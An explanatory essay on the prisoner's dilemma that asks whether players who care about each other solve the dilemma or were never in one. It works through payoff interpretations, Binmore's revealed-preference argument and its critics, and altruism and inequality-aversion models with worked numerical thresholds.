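# Whether shared values produce cooperation in dilemma games or only change the players' goals

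## The prisoner's dilemma and the question about shared values

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players in which each does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on game theory at the Rand Corporation, ran an experiment with such a game in early 1950. Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the first use of the name in print to a 1957 work by Luce and Raiffa. Social scientists have since applied the game widely. Pettit's *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory* mentions neighbours at odds over fences and noise, companies setting prices, and governments deciding whether to pollute or to arm.

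The story usually includes a condition about the prisoners' motives. In the encyclopedia's version, both care much more about their own freedom than about their accomplice's welfare. Many people who hear the puzzle immediately drop this condition and reply that two people who cared about each other would surely both keep quiet. Philosophers and game theorists disagree about whether this reply solves the puzzle or describes a different problem.

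### Why both players defect

Police have arrested two people for the same robbery and put them in separate cells. The prosecutor lacks the evidence to convict them of it, so she makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves five years. If both confess, each serves three years. If both stay silent, she can convict them only on a lesser charge, and each serves two years. The prisoners choose once, at the same time, and cannot talk to each other or make a binding agreement. The exact sentences don't matter much for now, and other versions of the story use different ones. Amadae's *Prisoners of Reason* (2015), for example, uses terms of zero, one, five and ten years.

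Staying silent is the cooperative move (C), because it helps the other prisoner, and confessing is defection (D). Table A gives the outcomes as years of freedom out of the next five, with the row player's years first in each cell. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the same four numbers in his essay *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, on the website Read the Sequences.

*Table A*

| | The other plays C | The other plays D |
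|---|---|---|
| **I play C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **I play D** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A player writes her own move first, so (D, C) means that she defects and the other cooperates. Each of her four payoffs has a letter:

- T, the temptation, is her payoff for (D, C). In Table A it is 5.
- R, the reward, is her payoff for (C, C), here 3.
- P, the punishment, is her payoff for (D, D), here 2.
- S, the sucker's payoff, is her payoff for (C, D), here 0.

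A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S for both players.

If the other prisoner stays silent, a prisoner gets 3 by staying silent and 5 by confessing. If the other confesses, she gets 0 by staying silent and 2 by confessing. Confessing is worth two extra years to her either way, so she doesn't have to guess what the other will do, or even know what the other wants. Game theorists say that confessing (D) *dominates* staying silent (C). The other prisoner faces the same numbers and confesses for the same reason. They each get 2, but would each have gotten 3 if both had stayed silent.

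The pair (D, D) is also the game's only *equilibrium*, a pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing her own move alone. A prisoner who switches to silence alone drops from 2 to 0. Mutual silence is not an equilibrium, since either prisoner could go from 3 to 5 by confessing. Pettit reduces the game to two conditions: defection dominates for each player, and mutual defection has a worse outcome than mutual cooperation. The equilibrium doesn't need its own condition because it follows from the dominance.

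### The assurance game and chicken

The argument for defecting depends on two comparisons. If the other player cooperates, a player prefers to defect because T is greater than R, and if the other defects, she still prefers to defect because P is greater than S. If either comparison were reversed, the players would be in a different game. The table assumes that both players rank the four payoffs in the same order.

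| If the other cooperates | If the other defects | Game | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| T > R, so defect | P > S, so defect | Prisoner's dilemma, provided that R > P | (D, D) |
| R > T, so cooperate | P > S, so defect | Assurance game | (C, C) and (D, D) |
| T > R, so defect | S > P, so cooperate | Chicken | (D, C) and (C, D) |
| R > T, so cooperate | S > P, so cooperate | Cooperating is each player's better move | (C, C) |

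An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry illustrates the assurance game with two hunters. Together they can catch a stag, worth 4 to each. Either can catch a hare instead, worth 3 whatever the other does, but a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0. Each should therefore hunt the stag if she is sure her partner will, and chase hares if she is sure her partner won't. Both prefer sharing the stag, and neither is tempted to exploit the other, but they can still fail to cooperate because each may doubt that the other will hunt the stag.

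In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. Each wants to keep going if the other swerves, and to swerve if the other keeps going. The payoffs are usually ranked T > R > S > P, with the crash (P) worst. Someone should swerve, but each driver would prefer that the other do it.

### Two strangers and two sisters

Suppose the prosecutor makes her offer to two strangers who met on the day of the robbery, and then makes the same offer to two sisters. The possible prison sentences are the same for both pairs, so Table A describes both cases correctly if its numbers are read as years of freedom.

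Those years are *material payoffs*: what a player receives in money, freedom or some other good, before anyone counts her concern for other people. A *utility payoff* is a number that ranks the outcomes by everything she cares about, including what happens to the other player. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry draws the same line. The consequence of a game can be a material prize, or it can be something like feeling guilt, and the theory deals only with how the players evaluate that consequence. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, adds that such numbers give an order and nothing more, so that replacing a player's top payoff with 12,468 would leave the game as it was. (How much a utility payoff has to take in is a matter of dispute.)

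The distinction makes no difference for the strangers. Each wants her own freedom and does not care about the other's, so her utility payoff is higher the fewer years she serves, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma.

A sister may rank the outcomes differently. Going free while her sister serves five years could be far worse for her than two years each. If so, she ranks (C, C) above (D, C), which puts R above T, and the first half of the argument for confessing no longer applies to her. The second half may still apply. If she would stay silent with her sister but would not serve five years for a sister who had confessed, she still ranks P above S, and two such sisters are in an assurance game. If each would gladly serve the five years as long as the other went free, S is above P as well, and silence is each sister's better move whatever the other does.

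Even the game theorist Ken Binmore, who is sceptical of large claims about human kindness, accepts in *Why do people cooperate?* (2006) that people have some concern for others, which he traces to the sacrifices that animals make for their kin. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that when experimenters had real twins play a prisoner's dilemma, the twins were more likely to cooperate than strangers were. This fits the sisters' case but doesn't show why the twins cooperated.

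### Solved, or never faced

If both sisters stay silent because each wants the other free, they serve two years each, while the strangers serve three. The question is whether the sisters have solved a prisoner's dilemma or were never in one.

One answer is that the sisters solved the dilemma, in the way people generally do. The prosecutor offered both pairs the same terms. The strangers betrayed each other, but the sisters cooperated because each cared about the other. An account of human cooperation that ignored such concern would leave out much of what it had to explain. Hume complained in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that some philosophers' descriptions of human selfishness were "as wide of nature as any accounts of monsters". In an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky similarly calls the prisoners' story fake because it requires people to pretend to a selfishness they don't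 have. Economists have built concern for others into their models. Gintis (2005) describes work in which the players choose as rationally as any in the textbooks but care about the other players' payoffs as well as their own. Rational choice allows for such preferences, and on this view it would be odd to deny the sisters credit for cooperating merely because they wanted to.

The other answer is that the sisters were never in a prisoner's dilemma. Whether a situation is one depends on how the players rank the outcomes, and the sisters don't rank them in the required order. Tilley (1999), in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, defines the game by utility payoffs. It needs players who disagree, because the outcome in which one player defects alone is her favourite and the other's least favourite. If the two players share a single ranking, no dilemma can arise. Tilley quotes C. L.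 Sheng's claim that altruism serves the purpose of "solving the prisoner's dilemma", and remarks that by "solving" Sheng seems to mean preventing. Even on that reading, Tilley thinks the claim is too broad, since some altruists face dilemmas of their own. Yudkowsky also holds that altruism can remove the dilemma. He writes that for someone with an impulse toward altruism, the game lacks the critical payoff matrix, whatever sums of money are involved.

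Pettit has a smaller case that works the same way, in which the two prisoners talk before they choose and each promises to stay silent. If the payoffs haven't changed, each still does better by confessing and will break the promise. If the promise does keep them silent, it is because keeping their word now matters to each of them. R has then become more attractive than T, so the talking helped by ending the dilemma.

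This side can also draw on Hume. In the same chapter, which a modern reprint titles *Justice and Property*, he argues that if people had "extensive generosity" the rules of justice would become useless, because those rules are a response to the limits of human benevolence. The parallel argument is that cooperation is a problem because people want different things, so an answer that starts by making them want the same thing does not address the problem.

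The dispute may seem to be only about a word, since both sides agree on what the sisters want, what they do and how long they spend in prison. In a blog post, Michael Bench-Capon sees merit in both positions. He finds it annoying when people offer altruism as the solution, because the set-up says that each prisoner cares only about her own sentence, but he concedes that the puzzle is meant to resemble real life, where people do care about each other at least a bit.

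But the difference between the two answers matters in practice. The sisters' concern for each other explains well why they left prison a year before the strangers. It doesn't show what two people should do when they really want different things, because the strangers can't use the sisters' solution without first coming to want something else.

### True cooperation

*True cooperation* here means making the cooperative move while still preferring the outcome (D, C) to (C, C), a narrower sense that keeps these two inquiries apart. A prisoner truly cooperates if, all things considered, she would rather confess and walk free while the other stays silent than have both stay silent, but she stays silent anyway. By this definition the sisters do not truly cooperate. The term implies no criticism of them, since they have the better outcome and probably the better relationship.

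A preference for (D, C) over (C, C) is informative only where defecting is also the better reply to defection, as it is in the prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, a driver has the same preference but may swerve only because she expects the other car to keep coming. Pettit raises a harder problem. If payoffs reflect a person's preferences all things considered, he remarks, it hardly makes sense to think that she fails to maximise them. If he is right, true cooperation may be impossible in a prisoner's dilemma with such payoffs, and anyone who seems to manage it has different payoffs from those stated.

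The word "cooperation" has several senses. Many experimenters count a player as cooperating if she chooses C, for whatever reason. Amadae imagines a series of prisoners who would all pass that test. One is a commando who stays silent out of training and honour. Another thinks of herself as part of a team, and reasons that the two of them do better by keeping quiet, although she may personally do better by confessing. A third expects anyone who reasons as she does to reach the same conclusion, and picks silence because it is the better conclusion for both to reach. All three choose C, but it is far from obvious which of them still prefers (D, C). Philosophers of joint action use the word to mean people doing a thing together, which can be hard even when no one is tempted to defect.

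To judge a case like the sisters', then, a reader has to make several checks, in this order:

1. Fix what the numbers measure. Years in prison are one thing, and a ranking by everything the prisoner cares about is another.
2. If the numbers are material payoffs, add each player's concern for the other and work out the utility payoffs that result.
3. Compare T with R and P with S again, and see which game the players are now in. Concern for the other can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game or chicken, and it can also be too weak to change anything.
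4. If the two players now rank every outcome alike, ask whether anything is left for them to work out together.
5. If a player chose C, ask whether she had changed her goal, so that C served it, or had kept the goal and acted against it.
6. Look for evidence of her reasons apart from the move, because silence out of love and silence on principle look the same to the prosecutor.

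## Deciding what the payoffs measure

A 5 in the cell for (D, C) can mean several things, and some of the disagreement about the two sisters comes from people reading the same table differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes more than one interpretation of the game. The payoffs can represent each player's self-interest, or they can represent any goals at all, in which case the lesson is that people who each pursue their own goals rationally may all do worse by those goals. Other writers treat the game as a choice between selfishness and a socially desirable altruism. Compassion is no puzzle for them, since a compassionate player simply chooses altruism. But if the payoffs cover all of a player's goals, they should already include her compassion.

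### Five readings and one compassionate prisoner

Take a prisoner called Ruth, who gets the prosecutor's offer from Table A together with her accomplice Daniel. Each of her numbers could record any of the following:

- *Material gain*: how many of the next five years she spends free.
- *Welfare*: how well her life goes for her, which depends on her state of mind as well as her freedom.
- *Preferences all things considered*: how high she ranks the outcome once she has weighed everything she cares about.
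- *Choices*: whether she would pick this outcome over another.
- *Judged goodness*: how good she thinks the outcome is when she gives her own interests no special place.

Ruth is compassionate, but that word could describe three states of mind. She might suffer when Daniel suffers. She might want him to do well, whether or not his fate affects her mood. Or she might merely judge it good when he does well, and do nothing about it. Most compassionate people are probably in all three states at once, so the states are easy to confuse.

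Suppose Ruth has only the feeling. If she walks free while Daniel serves five years, her misery will be as bad for her as four years in prison. For simplicity, suppose the other outcomes don't distress her. She still gets five years of freedom from (D, C), so the material table doesn't change, but her welfare from that outcome drops from 5 to 1. This puts T below R while P stays above S, so in terms of welfare she is in an assurance game. Her preferences may still differ from her welfare. If she has a young son, for example, she may accept the misery for his sake and rank (D, C) first anyway. She could also treat the feeling without helping Daniel, since a drug that made her forget him would do as much for her as his release.

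The drug would be useless to Ruth if she wants Daniel to be free. If she emigrates after her release and never hears of him again, his fate can't affect her mood, so her welfare numbers stay the same (unless welfare consists in getting what one wants, as some philosophers hold). But her preferences may change a good deal. If she wants his freedom enough, she ranks (C, C) above (D, C) and will probably choose accordingly. She may want him free even if she thinks he deserves prison.

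Finally, Ruth may judge one outcome better without acting on that judgment. The two of them have six years of freedom between them if both stay silent and only five if she alone confesses. Counting everyone's years equally, she concludes that (C, C) is the better outcome. She still confesses, just as a person may agree that her savings would do more good as famine relief and keep them anyway.

| What the numbers record | Ruth suffers at Daniel's loss | Ruth wants Daniel free | Ruth only judges his freedom good |
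|---|---|---|---|
| Material gain | No change | No change | No change |
| Welfare | Change | No change if she never learns his fate | No change |
| Preferences all things considered | Change if the suffering weighs enough with her | Change if she wants it enough | No change |
| Choices | Change if she would act to avoid the suffering | Change if she would act on the wish | No change |
| Judged goodness | Change if she counts her own misery as a bad thing | No change | Change |

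A change in the numbers may be too small to change the game. If Ruth's misery had been only as bad as one year in prison, her welfare from (D, C) would have been 4, and T would have stayed above R.

Game theorists who use utility payoffs normally mean them to represent either preferences or choices. Which one they mean determines whether a person could ever cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, so the distinction matters even though Ruth's preferences and choices agree in most of these cases.

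### Binmore's argument from choices

Economists say that a person *reveals* a preference when she picks one thing while another is available. Binmore applies this idea to games in *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007), where he points out that the payoffs in his examples will not usually be money, and that the theory assumes nothing about the players' motives except that they pursue their goals consistently. Gintis states the mathematical result behind such claims. Suppose that a person can compare any two outcomes, and that whenever she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C. One can then assign a number to each outcome such that she behaves as if she were maximising that number, whether she is selfish or generous.

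Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, quotes Binmore's argument. Binmore fills in Adam's half of the payoff table by asking what Adam would do if he knew the other player Eve's choice. If Adam would defect knowing that Eve had cooperated, Binmore writes a larger number for (D, C) than for (C, C), which puts T above R. If Adam would also defect knowing that Eve had defected, P goes above S. Adam's choice then doesn't depend on what he knows about Eve's, so if he is consistent, he will also defect when he doesn't know what she chose.

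Binmore argues that the theorist gives (D, C) the larger number because Adam would defect, so the number can't also be Adam's reason for defecting. Most people would say that Adam defects because (D, C) is worth more to him. Binmore calls this explanation the causal utility fallacy.

We can apply the same method to Ruth by asking what she would do if she knew that Daniel had stayed silent. If her compassion would keep her silent too, then R goes above T, and she isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. If she would confess, T stays above R, and her compassion makes no difference to the numbers, however sincere it is. If payoffs are assigned this way, nobody can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who seems to do so only shows that the payoff table was wrong.

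Binmore therefore sees no paradox in rational players defecting. He compares looking for one to asking why strong swimmers drown when someone has set their feet in concrete, and in *Why all the fuss?* (2015) he calls the analysis of the game trivial. Critics complain that such reasoning is tautological. In *Rational Decisions* (2009), Binmore more or less agrees, and asks what could be better for someone who wants an uncontroversial framework. He also acknowledges that the theory can't model people who deliberately change their own basic preferences by taking up habits that will grow on them. This limitation matters here because people can come to share values by living together and acting kindly until it becomes second nature.

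Binmore has another argument, which doesn't depend on choices. According to Lehtinen, Binmore distinguishes *modelling* a game (writing down the moves and payoffs) from *analysing* it (working out what the players will do). Anything that might motivate the players belongs in the modelling. Someone who accepts Table A as a full account of Ruth's preferences, and then objects that she would stay silent out of loyalty, has changed the game. Lehtinen thinks this rule is right but denies that it has anything to do with revealed preference, since a theorist can fix the payoffs before the analysis wherever she got them.

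### Lehtinen's objections

Lehtinen also agrees with Binmore that rational players confess. Let p be the probability that Daniel stays silent. If Ruth's payoffs are utilities, her expected utility is 5p + 2(1 − p) = 3p + 2 if she confesses and 3p if she stays silent, so confessing is better by 2 whatever p is. Lehtinen and Binmore disagree about whether the payoffs could be derived from her choices.

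One problem is that, if the theory is correct, two players in a prisoner's dilemma both defect, so an observer never sees the other three outcomes. The observer can't even tell which game they are playing, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the assurance game. Two sisters in an assurance game who each feared that the other would talk could both defect, just as two strangers would in a prisoner's dilemma.

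A deeper problem is that players in a game don't choose outcomes. Ruth picks a row of the table and Daniel picks a column. Lehtinen borrows an example from Hausman, in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth. Darcy's payoff is 3 if she accepts, 2 if he never asks, and 1 if she refuses. He prefers acceptance to refusal, but he can't reveal this by choosing between them, because that choice is Elizabeth's. Hausman makes the same point about the prisoner's dilemma, where each player prefers the outcomes in which the other cooperates. Ruth would rather have 5 than 2, and 3 than 0, but in both cases Daniel's choice determines which she gets. Such preferences are ordinary, and the chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of a man who prefers that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico.

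Choices in a game can also point to the wrong preference. In an example of Lehtinen's, one player goes left or right, and a second player then picks the final outcome:

| First player's move | Second player's options (first player's payoff, second player's payoff) |
|---|---|
| Left | (2, 4) or (0, 3) |
| Right | (3, 2) or (0, 3) |

The second player would pick (2, 4) after left and (0, 3) after right. The first player foresees this, goes left and gets 2. She would prefer the outcome worth 3, but she knows the second player would never let her have it. An observer who inferred her preferences from the result would wrongly conclude that she prefers the outcome worth 2.

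Binmore can reply that he never meant the choices players make during the game. His questions about Adam concern what Adam would do if he already knew Eve's move. Lehtinen accepts that payoffs can describe such imaginary choices, but he thinks the reply gives up most of what made revealed preference attractive. Adam doesn't know Eve's move, so the questions describe a different situation, in which Adam alone picks the outcome. Binmore has then altered the game while analysing it, which his own rule forbids. And if imaginary choices settle how people will play, it is hard to see why only some of them should count. Both players would choose (C, C) if offered only (C, C) or (D, D), but nobody infers from this that they will cooperate.

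This objection weakens Binmore's conclusion only slightly. The step from "Adam would defect if he knew Eve's move, whatever it was" to "Adam will defect" is very small, and Lehtinen also finds the principle behind it compelling. He argues only that it is a principle of rational choice, which a player could violate, and that it doesn't follow from the meaning of the word "payoff". The objection is more serious for anyone who wants a theory based only on observable behaviour, because imaginary choices are as unobservable as preferences.

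Lehtinen's remaining objection is that a theorist can't interpret a choice without knowing more than what was chosen. The economist Amartya Sen describes people who take an apple from a bowl of two but refuse an apple when only one is left. They seem to prefer an apple to nothing and also nothing to an apple. Binmore answers that the theorist has described the outcomes badly, because taking the last apple is rude and is therefore a different outcome from taking one of two. That is plausible, but as Lehtinen says, the theorist had to know about table manners to see it, and the list of choices did not include them. Sugden (1991) similarly concludes that if rationality is only consistency, a person's choices are consistent only from the perspective of some theory about them.

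Consistent choices can also mislead. Lehtinen imagines a guest who loathes milk but drinks it because his hosts would take a refusal as an insult. Someone who knew only that he accepted the milk would conclude that he likes it. Ruth's silence could be misread in the same way, because she would make the same choice whether she loved Daniel or feared his brothers.

### Hausman's alternative

Hausman keeps utility payoffs but takes them to represent a player's preferences, which he treats as states of mind. He defines preferences as *total subjective comparative evaluations*. They are comparative because they rank outcomes against each other, subjective because they exist in the player's mind and may differ from anyone else's, and total because they take in everything that matters to her. Ruth's ranking can therefore include her freedom, her son, her misery and Daniel's five years. It still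 differs from her judgement of what is good, since her own freedom may count for far more in the ranking than she thinks it should from an impartial point of view.

On this account, Hausman can say that a player defects partly because she prefers the result, an explanation Binmore forbids. Preferences combine with beliefs to explain choices. The player who went left in Lehtinen's example preferred the outcome worth 3 but believed that she couldn't get it, and neither the preference nor the belief explains her move on its own.

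Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that economic theories can be testable and still refer to things that nobody observes directly, such as preferences. He thinks economists who make the usual complaint, that nobody can see a preference, have misunderstood the reasonable demand that theories be testable. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the same position by comparing mental states to electrons, which physicists accept because theories that include them work well.

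What the payoffs measure affects what we learn about Ruth. Suppose she stays silent, and someone explains that she ranks (C, C) above (D, C) because she wants Daniel to be free. If the explanation is right, she should also pass up other chances to gain at his expense, and she should no longer stay silent if she comes to hate him. Both predictions could turn out to be wrong. But if "she ranks (C, C) higher" only means that she would stay silent, it gives us no information beyond that.

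Binmore also worries about empty explanations. In *Why do people cooperate?* he observes that a theorist can fit a utility function to any consistent behaviour by adding enough parameters, and he asks why anyone should care unless the function predicts behaviour in new situations. Experiments must settle whether concern for others passes that test. His demand is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with his refusal to discuss psychology. He thinks that many inexperienced players cooperate because they unconsciously follow a social norm from everyday life. Lehtinen points out that this is as much a psychological hypothesis as concern for others is.

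On balance, Hausman's reading is better for judging cases like Ruth's. It allows everything Binmore's modelling rule requires, and it still lets us ask why a player chose as she did. Its weak point is the word "total", which is a problem when someone claims to have acted against her preferences.

### What happens to the claim that shared values dissolve the dilemma

If the table lists years of freedom, the claim that shared values dissolve the dilemma is false. The prosecutor's terms stay the same however much Ruth and Daniel agree with and adore each other. Their values may well lead both of them to stay silent, but the material dilemma would still exist, so "solved" describes the result better than "dissolved".

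If the numbers measure welfare, the claim is empirical, and whether it is true depends on the person. T falls below R only if Ruth's misery over her friend's imprisonment is worse for her than losing two years of freedom. Some people would suffer that much, but others would soon recover.

If the payoffs measure preferences, two players who rank the outcomes identically can't be in a prisoner's dilemma, as Tilley points out. That follows from logic, but showing that a particular pair of people share a ranking takes evidence. Two members of the same church may share nearly every conviction, and each may still want to be the one who goes home.

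On Binmore's reading, the claim seems to be true by definition, at least for pairs who cooperate, because people who would cooperate weren't in a prisoner's dilemma. But shared values have no special role here, since Ruth would also escape the dilemma if she stayed silent from fear or habit. The definition gives no reason to expect that people who share values *will* cooperate. That is a factual claim, and anyone who defends it by appealing to the meaning of "payoff" has confused it with the one that is true by definition.

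If the payoffs measure how good each player judges an outcome to be, two players who apply the same impartial standard will agree on the number for each outcome, so the table can't be a prisoner's dilemma. But if neither of them acts on those judgements, both will confess and serve three years, and their agreement about which outcome is best won't have shortened their sentences.

### Where true cooperation is possible

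How hard true cooperation is depends on what it means for a player to still prefer (D, C) to (C, C). If it means only that (D, C) gives the player more years of freedom, true cooperation is common. Even the two sisters manage it, since each gives up two years of freedom she could have had by confessing. If it means that (D, C) leaves the player better off, true cooperation is also common, because people regularly accept a worse life for someone else's sake. Both definitions are too easy to meet, because they count any sacrifice as true cooperation, including one the player wholeheartedly wants to make.

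A player can also cooperate against her judgement of what is good. Suppose Ruth is a surgeon who is convinced that her two extra years of freedom would do more good than Daniel's three. She judges (D, C) to be the best outcome but can't bring herself to betray him. Her choice really does conflict with her judgement, but her feelings for Daniel may have put (C, C) at the top of her preferences, in which case she gets what she most wants.

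Binmore's reading rules out true cooperation. If Ruth would stay silent knowing that Daniel had, then R is above T by definition. That leaves one strange case, in which she would confess if she knew Daniel's move, whatever it was, but stays silent when she doesn't know. Binmore would call her inconsistent. Lehtinen adds that on Binmore's approach game theorists would then decline to analyse her game, because an inconsistent player has no utility payoffs.

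The remaining option is preferences all things considered, and experts disagree about whether a player can act against payoffs of this kind. Pettit doubted that a person could fail to maximise payoffs that already reflect all her preferences. Lehtinen thinks a player could cooperate in a real prisoner's dilemma, although it would be irrational. Elsewhere in the same article, he says that if someone cooperates, the payoff table can't have fully described her motives and constraints. His two remarks are compatible if he assumes in the second that the player is rational.

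Hausman's account allows for true cooperation in principle, because it distinguishes preferences from choices. If Ruth misheard the prosecutor and believes that silence will set her free, she makes the cooperative move while preferring (D, C). Her mistake satisfies the definition, but it isn't what people who admire cooperation have in mind. In the more interesting case, Ruth understands the offer and would still rather walk free while Daniel stays silent, but she stays silent for a reason, such as a promise or a principle. Sen calls this commitment. But her reason evidently matters to her, and a *total* ranking includes everything that matters to her. If the promise belongs in the ranking, she probably preferred (C, C) after all. Defending true cooperation in this case requires explaining how a reason can determine what she does without also changing which outcome she prefers.

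## Adding concern for the other player and recalculating the game

Table A lists years of freedom, so it leaves out whatever Ruth feels about Daniel's sentence. The simplest way to add her concern is to count each of his years as a fraction of one of her own:

utility payoff = own material payoff + α × the other player's material payoff

The number α is the *concern weight*. At α = 0 Ruth cares only about her own freedom, and at α = 1 she values a year of Daniel's freedom as much as a year of her own.

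The model goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth's *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine, 2017) traces to the 1880s a version in which a player divides one unit of weight between herself and the other player. Giving 60 percent to herself and 40 percent to him is the same as α = 2/3, because only the ratio of the two weights matters.

### How much concern is enough

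Suppose Daniel stays silent. If Ruth also stays silent instead of confessing, she gives up two years (3 instead of 5) and Daniel gains three (3 instead of 0). Silence is therefore her better reply if she values three of his years more than two of her own, which requires α to be above 2/3.

Now suppose Daniel confesses. Ruth again loses two years by staying silent, since she gets 0 instead of 2, and Daniel again gains three, since he gets 5 instead of 2. So she needs the same concern weight as before.

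In any prisoner's dilemma, each threshold is what cooperating costs the player divided by what it gives the other:

- C is the better reply to C when α is above (T − R)/(R − S).
- C is the better reply to D when α is above (P − S)/(T − P).

Exactly at a threshold, she is indifferent. The next table gives Ruth's utility payoffs in Table A for three concern weights.

| Outcome | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
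|---|---|---|---|
| (D, C) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (C, C) | 3 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| (D, D) | 2 | 3 | 3.6 |
| (C, D) | 0 | 2.5 | 4 |

A prisoner with α = 0.5 cares a good deal about her accomplice, probably more than most people care about a stranger. But she still ranks the outcomes in the order that makes a prisoner's dilemma, so two such prisoners will both confess. At α = 0.8, silence is her better move whatever Daniel does. Even if he confesses and her silence means serving five years, she values that outcome at 4, compared with 3.6 if they both confess.

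Both players need enough concern. If Ruth has α = 0.8 and Daniel has α = 0, she stays silent, he confesses, and she serves five years while he goes free. Powers and colleagues point out that unequal concern can make a symmetric game asymmetric. They also allow negative weights, for players who want each other to do badly.

### Which game appears

In Table A the dilemma disappears all at once because the payoffs happen to make the two thresholds equal. If the prosecutor gives each prisoner four years when both confess, P falls from 2 to 1. Staying silent while Daniel confesses then adds only one year to Ruth's sentence and takes four off his, so the second threshold drops to 1/4, while the first is still 2/3. At α = 0.5 her utility payoffs are 5 for (D, C), 4.5 for (C, C), 2.5 for (C, D) and 1.5 for (D, D). She wants to confess if Daniel is silent and to stay silent if he confesses, so two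 such prisoners are playing chicken.

Suppose instead that P is 2 again, but two silent prisoners serve only one year each, so R is 4. If Ruth matches Daniel's silence, she now serves one more year and he serves four fewer. The first threshold is 1/4 and the second is 2/3. At α = 0.5 they are playing an assurance game, in which Ruth gets 6 from (C, C), 5 from (D, C), 3 from (D, D) and 2.5 from (C, D).

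The general rule compares two losses from cooperating. T − R is what a player gives up by not exploiting a cooperator, and P − S is what she loses by cooperating with a defector. Economists often call the first temptation (or greed) and the second fear.

| | α below both thresholds | α between them | α above both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T − R is larger | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | C is the better move |
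| The two are equal | Prisoner's dilemma | No such range | C is the better move |
| P − S is larger | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | C is the better move |

The rule assumes both players have the same weight and the material game is a prisoner's dilemma. Concern can also turn some harmless games into dilemmas. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas via Rational Reciprocity* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) uses the same two thresholds to sort individual players. Players above both are unconditional cooperators, and those below both are unconditional defectors. A player between them is either a conditional cooperator, who does what the other does, or a conditional defector, who does the opposite.

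A threshold can be above 1, and then even equal concern for the other player is not enough. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, cites an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini with T = 7, P = 2 and S = 1. As the experimenters raised R from 3 to 6 in steps of one, the share of players who cooperated rose from 23 percent to 34, 51 and then 60 percent. Over the same range, the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator falls from 2 to 1/5, while the threshold for cooperating with a defector stays at 1/5. The increase in cooperation matches the model's prediction but supports the model only weakly, since almost any theory predicts more cooperation when its payoff is higher.

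### What the concern weight assumes

The size of the differences between material payoffs matters here because the model weighs Ruth's losses against Daniel's gains. Hausman's point that only the order of the numbers matters therefore doesn't apply to these payoffs. If his top payoff of 12,468 replaced T in Table A, Ruth would need a concern weight of 4,155 to stay silent when Daniel does.

Years may not be the right scale, because the first year out of prison could matter more to someone than the fifth. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, a paper about artificial agents that learn to cooperate, take the logarithm of each payoff before adding concern. Going from one year to two then counts as much as going from three to six. Their threshold of concern for replying to C with C is (log T − log R)/(log R − log S).

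This formula can't be applied to Table A, because the table contains a zero and zero has no logarithm. But we can describe the same sentences by counting freedom over the next six years instead of five, which raises every number by one, to 6, 4, 3 and 1. The linear thresholds stay at 2/3, but the logarithmic ones are about 0.29 for replying to silence and 1.58 for replying to a confession. A prisoner with α = 0.5 is therefore in a dilemma by the linear measure and in an assurance game by the logarithmic one, although the sentences and her concern weight are the same. If we say that she cares half as much about him as about herself, we also have to say whether we are weighing years of freedom or their logarithms.

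The model also counts only Daniel's material payoff. Ruth might instead care about his whole utility payoff, which includes his concern for her, which includes her concern for him, and so on. Let r and d be Ruth's and Daniel's years, and let α and β be the weights they give each other. If each adds the other's whole utility payoff, Ruth's works out as (r + αd)/(1 − αβ). In ordinary cases, where αβ is below 1, this is the old formula multiplied by a positive constant, so she ranks the outcomes as before and cooperation is no easier. If both weights are 1, the denominator is zero and the equations no longer fix anyone's payoff. Powers and colleagues go further and conclude that pure altruism is logically inconsistent unless some selfishness balances it.

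### Dislike of inequality

A player who adds up weighted payoffs doesn't care how they are distributed. Xu and colleagues object that someone who only maximised total welfare might conclude that a healthy person should give a kidney to a stranger, however unfair the sacrifice. Many people who care about others also care about fairness, and including that concern in their payoffs can produce a different game.

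In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of people who dislike unequal outcomes. In its two-player form, a player's utility is her own material payoff minus a for every unit she is behind the other player, or minus b for every unit she is ahead.

If Daniel stays silent and Ruth confesses, she is five years ahead, so the outcome is worth 5 − 5b to her. If both stay silent, they are equal and the outcome is worth 3, so she prefers mutual silence when b is above 0.4. If Daniel confesses, confessing is worth 2 to her and staying silent is worth 0 − 5a, so confessing is the better reply however large a is. When b is above 0.4, Ruth is therefore in an assurance game, because her best reply is to match Daniel's choice.

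In every prisoner's dilemma, players who dislike inequality still do best to defect against a defector. Cooperating would give them a lower payoff and leave them with less than the other player, which they also dislike. Their dislike of inequality therefore never turns the game into chicken or leads them to cooperate unconditionally.

When Ruth is ahead, the two models agree, because losing 0.4 per unit of the gap is the same as giving Daniel 40 percent of her total concern, or α = 2/3. When she is behind, the linear altruist still wants Daniel to have more, but the player who dislikes inequality wants him to have less. We can tell the models apart by asking what Ruth would do if she knew that Daniel had confessed.

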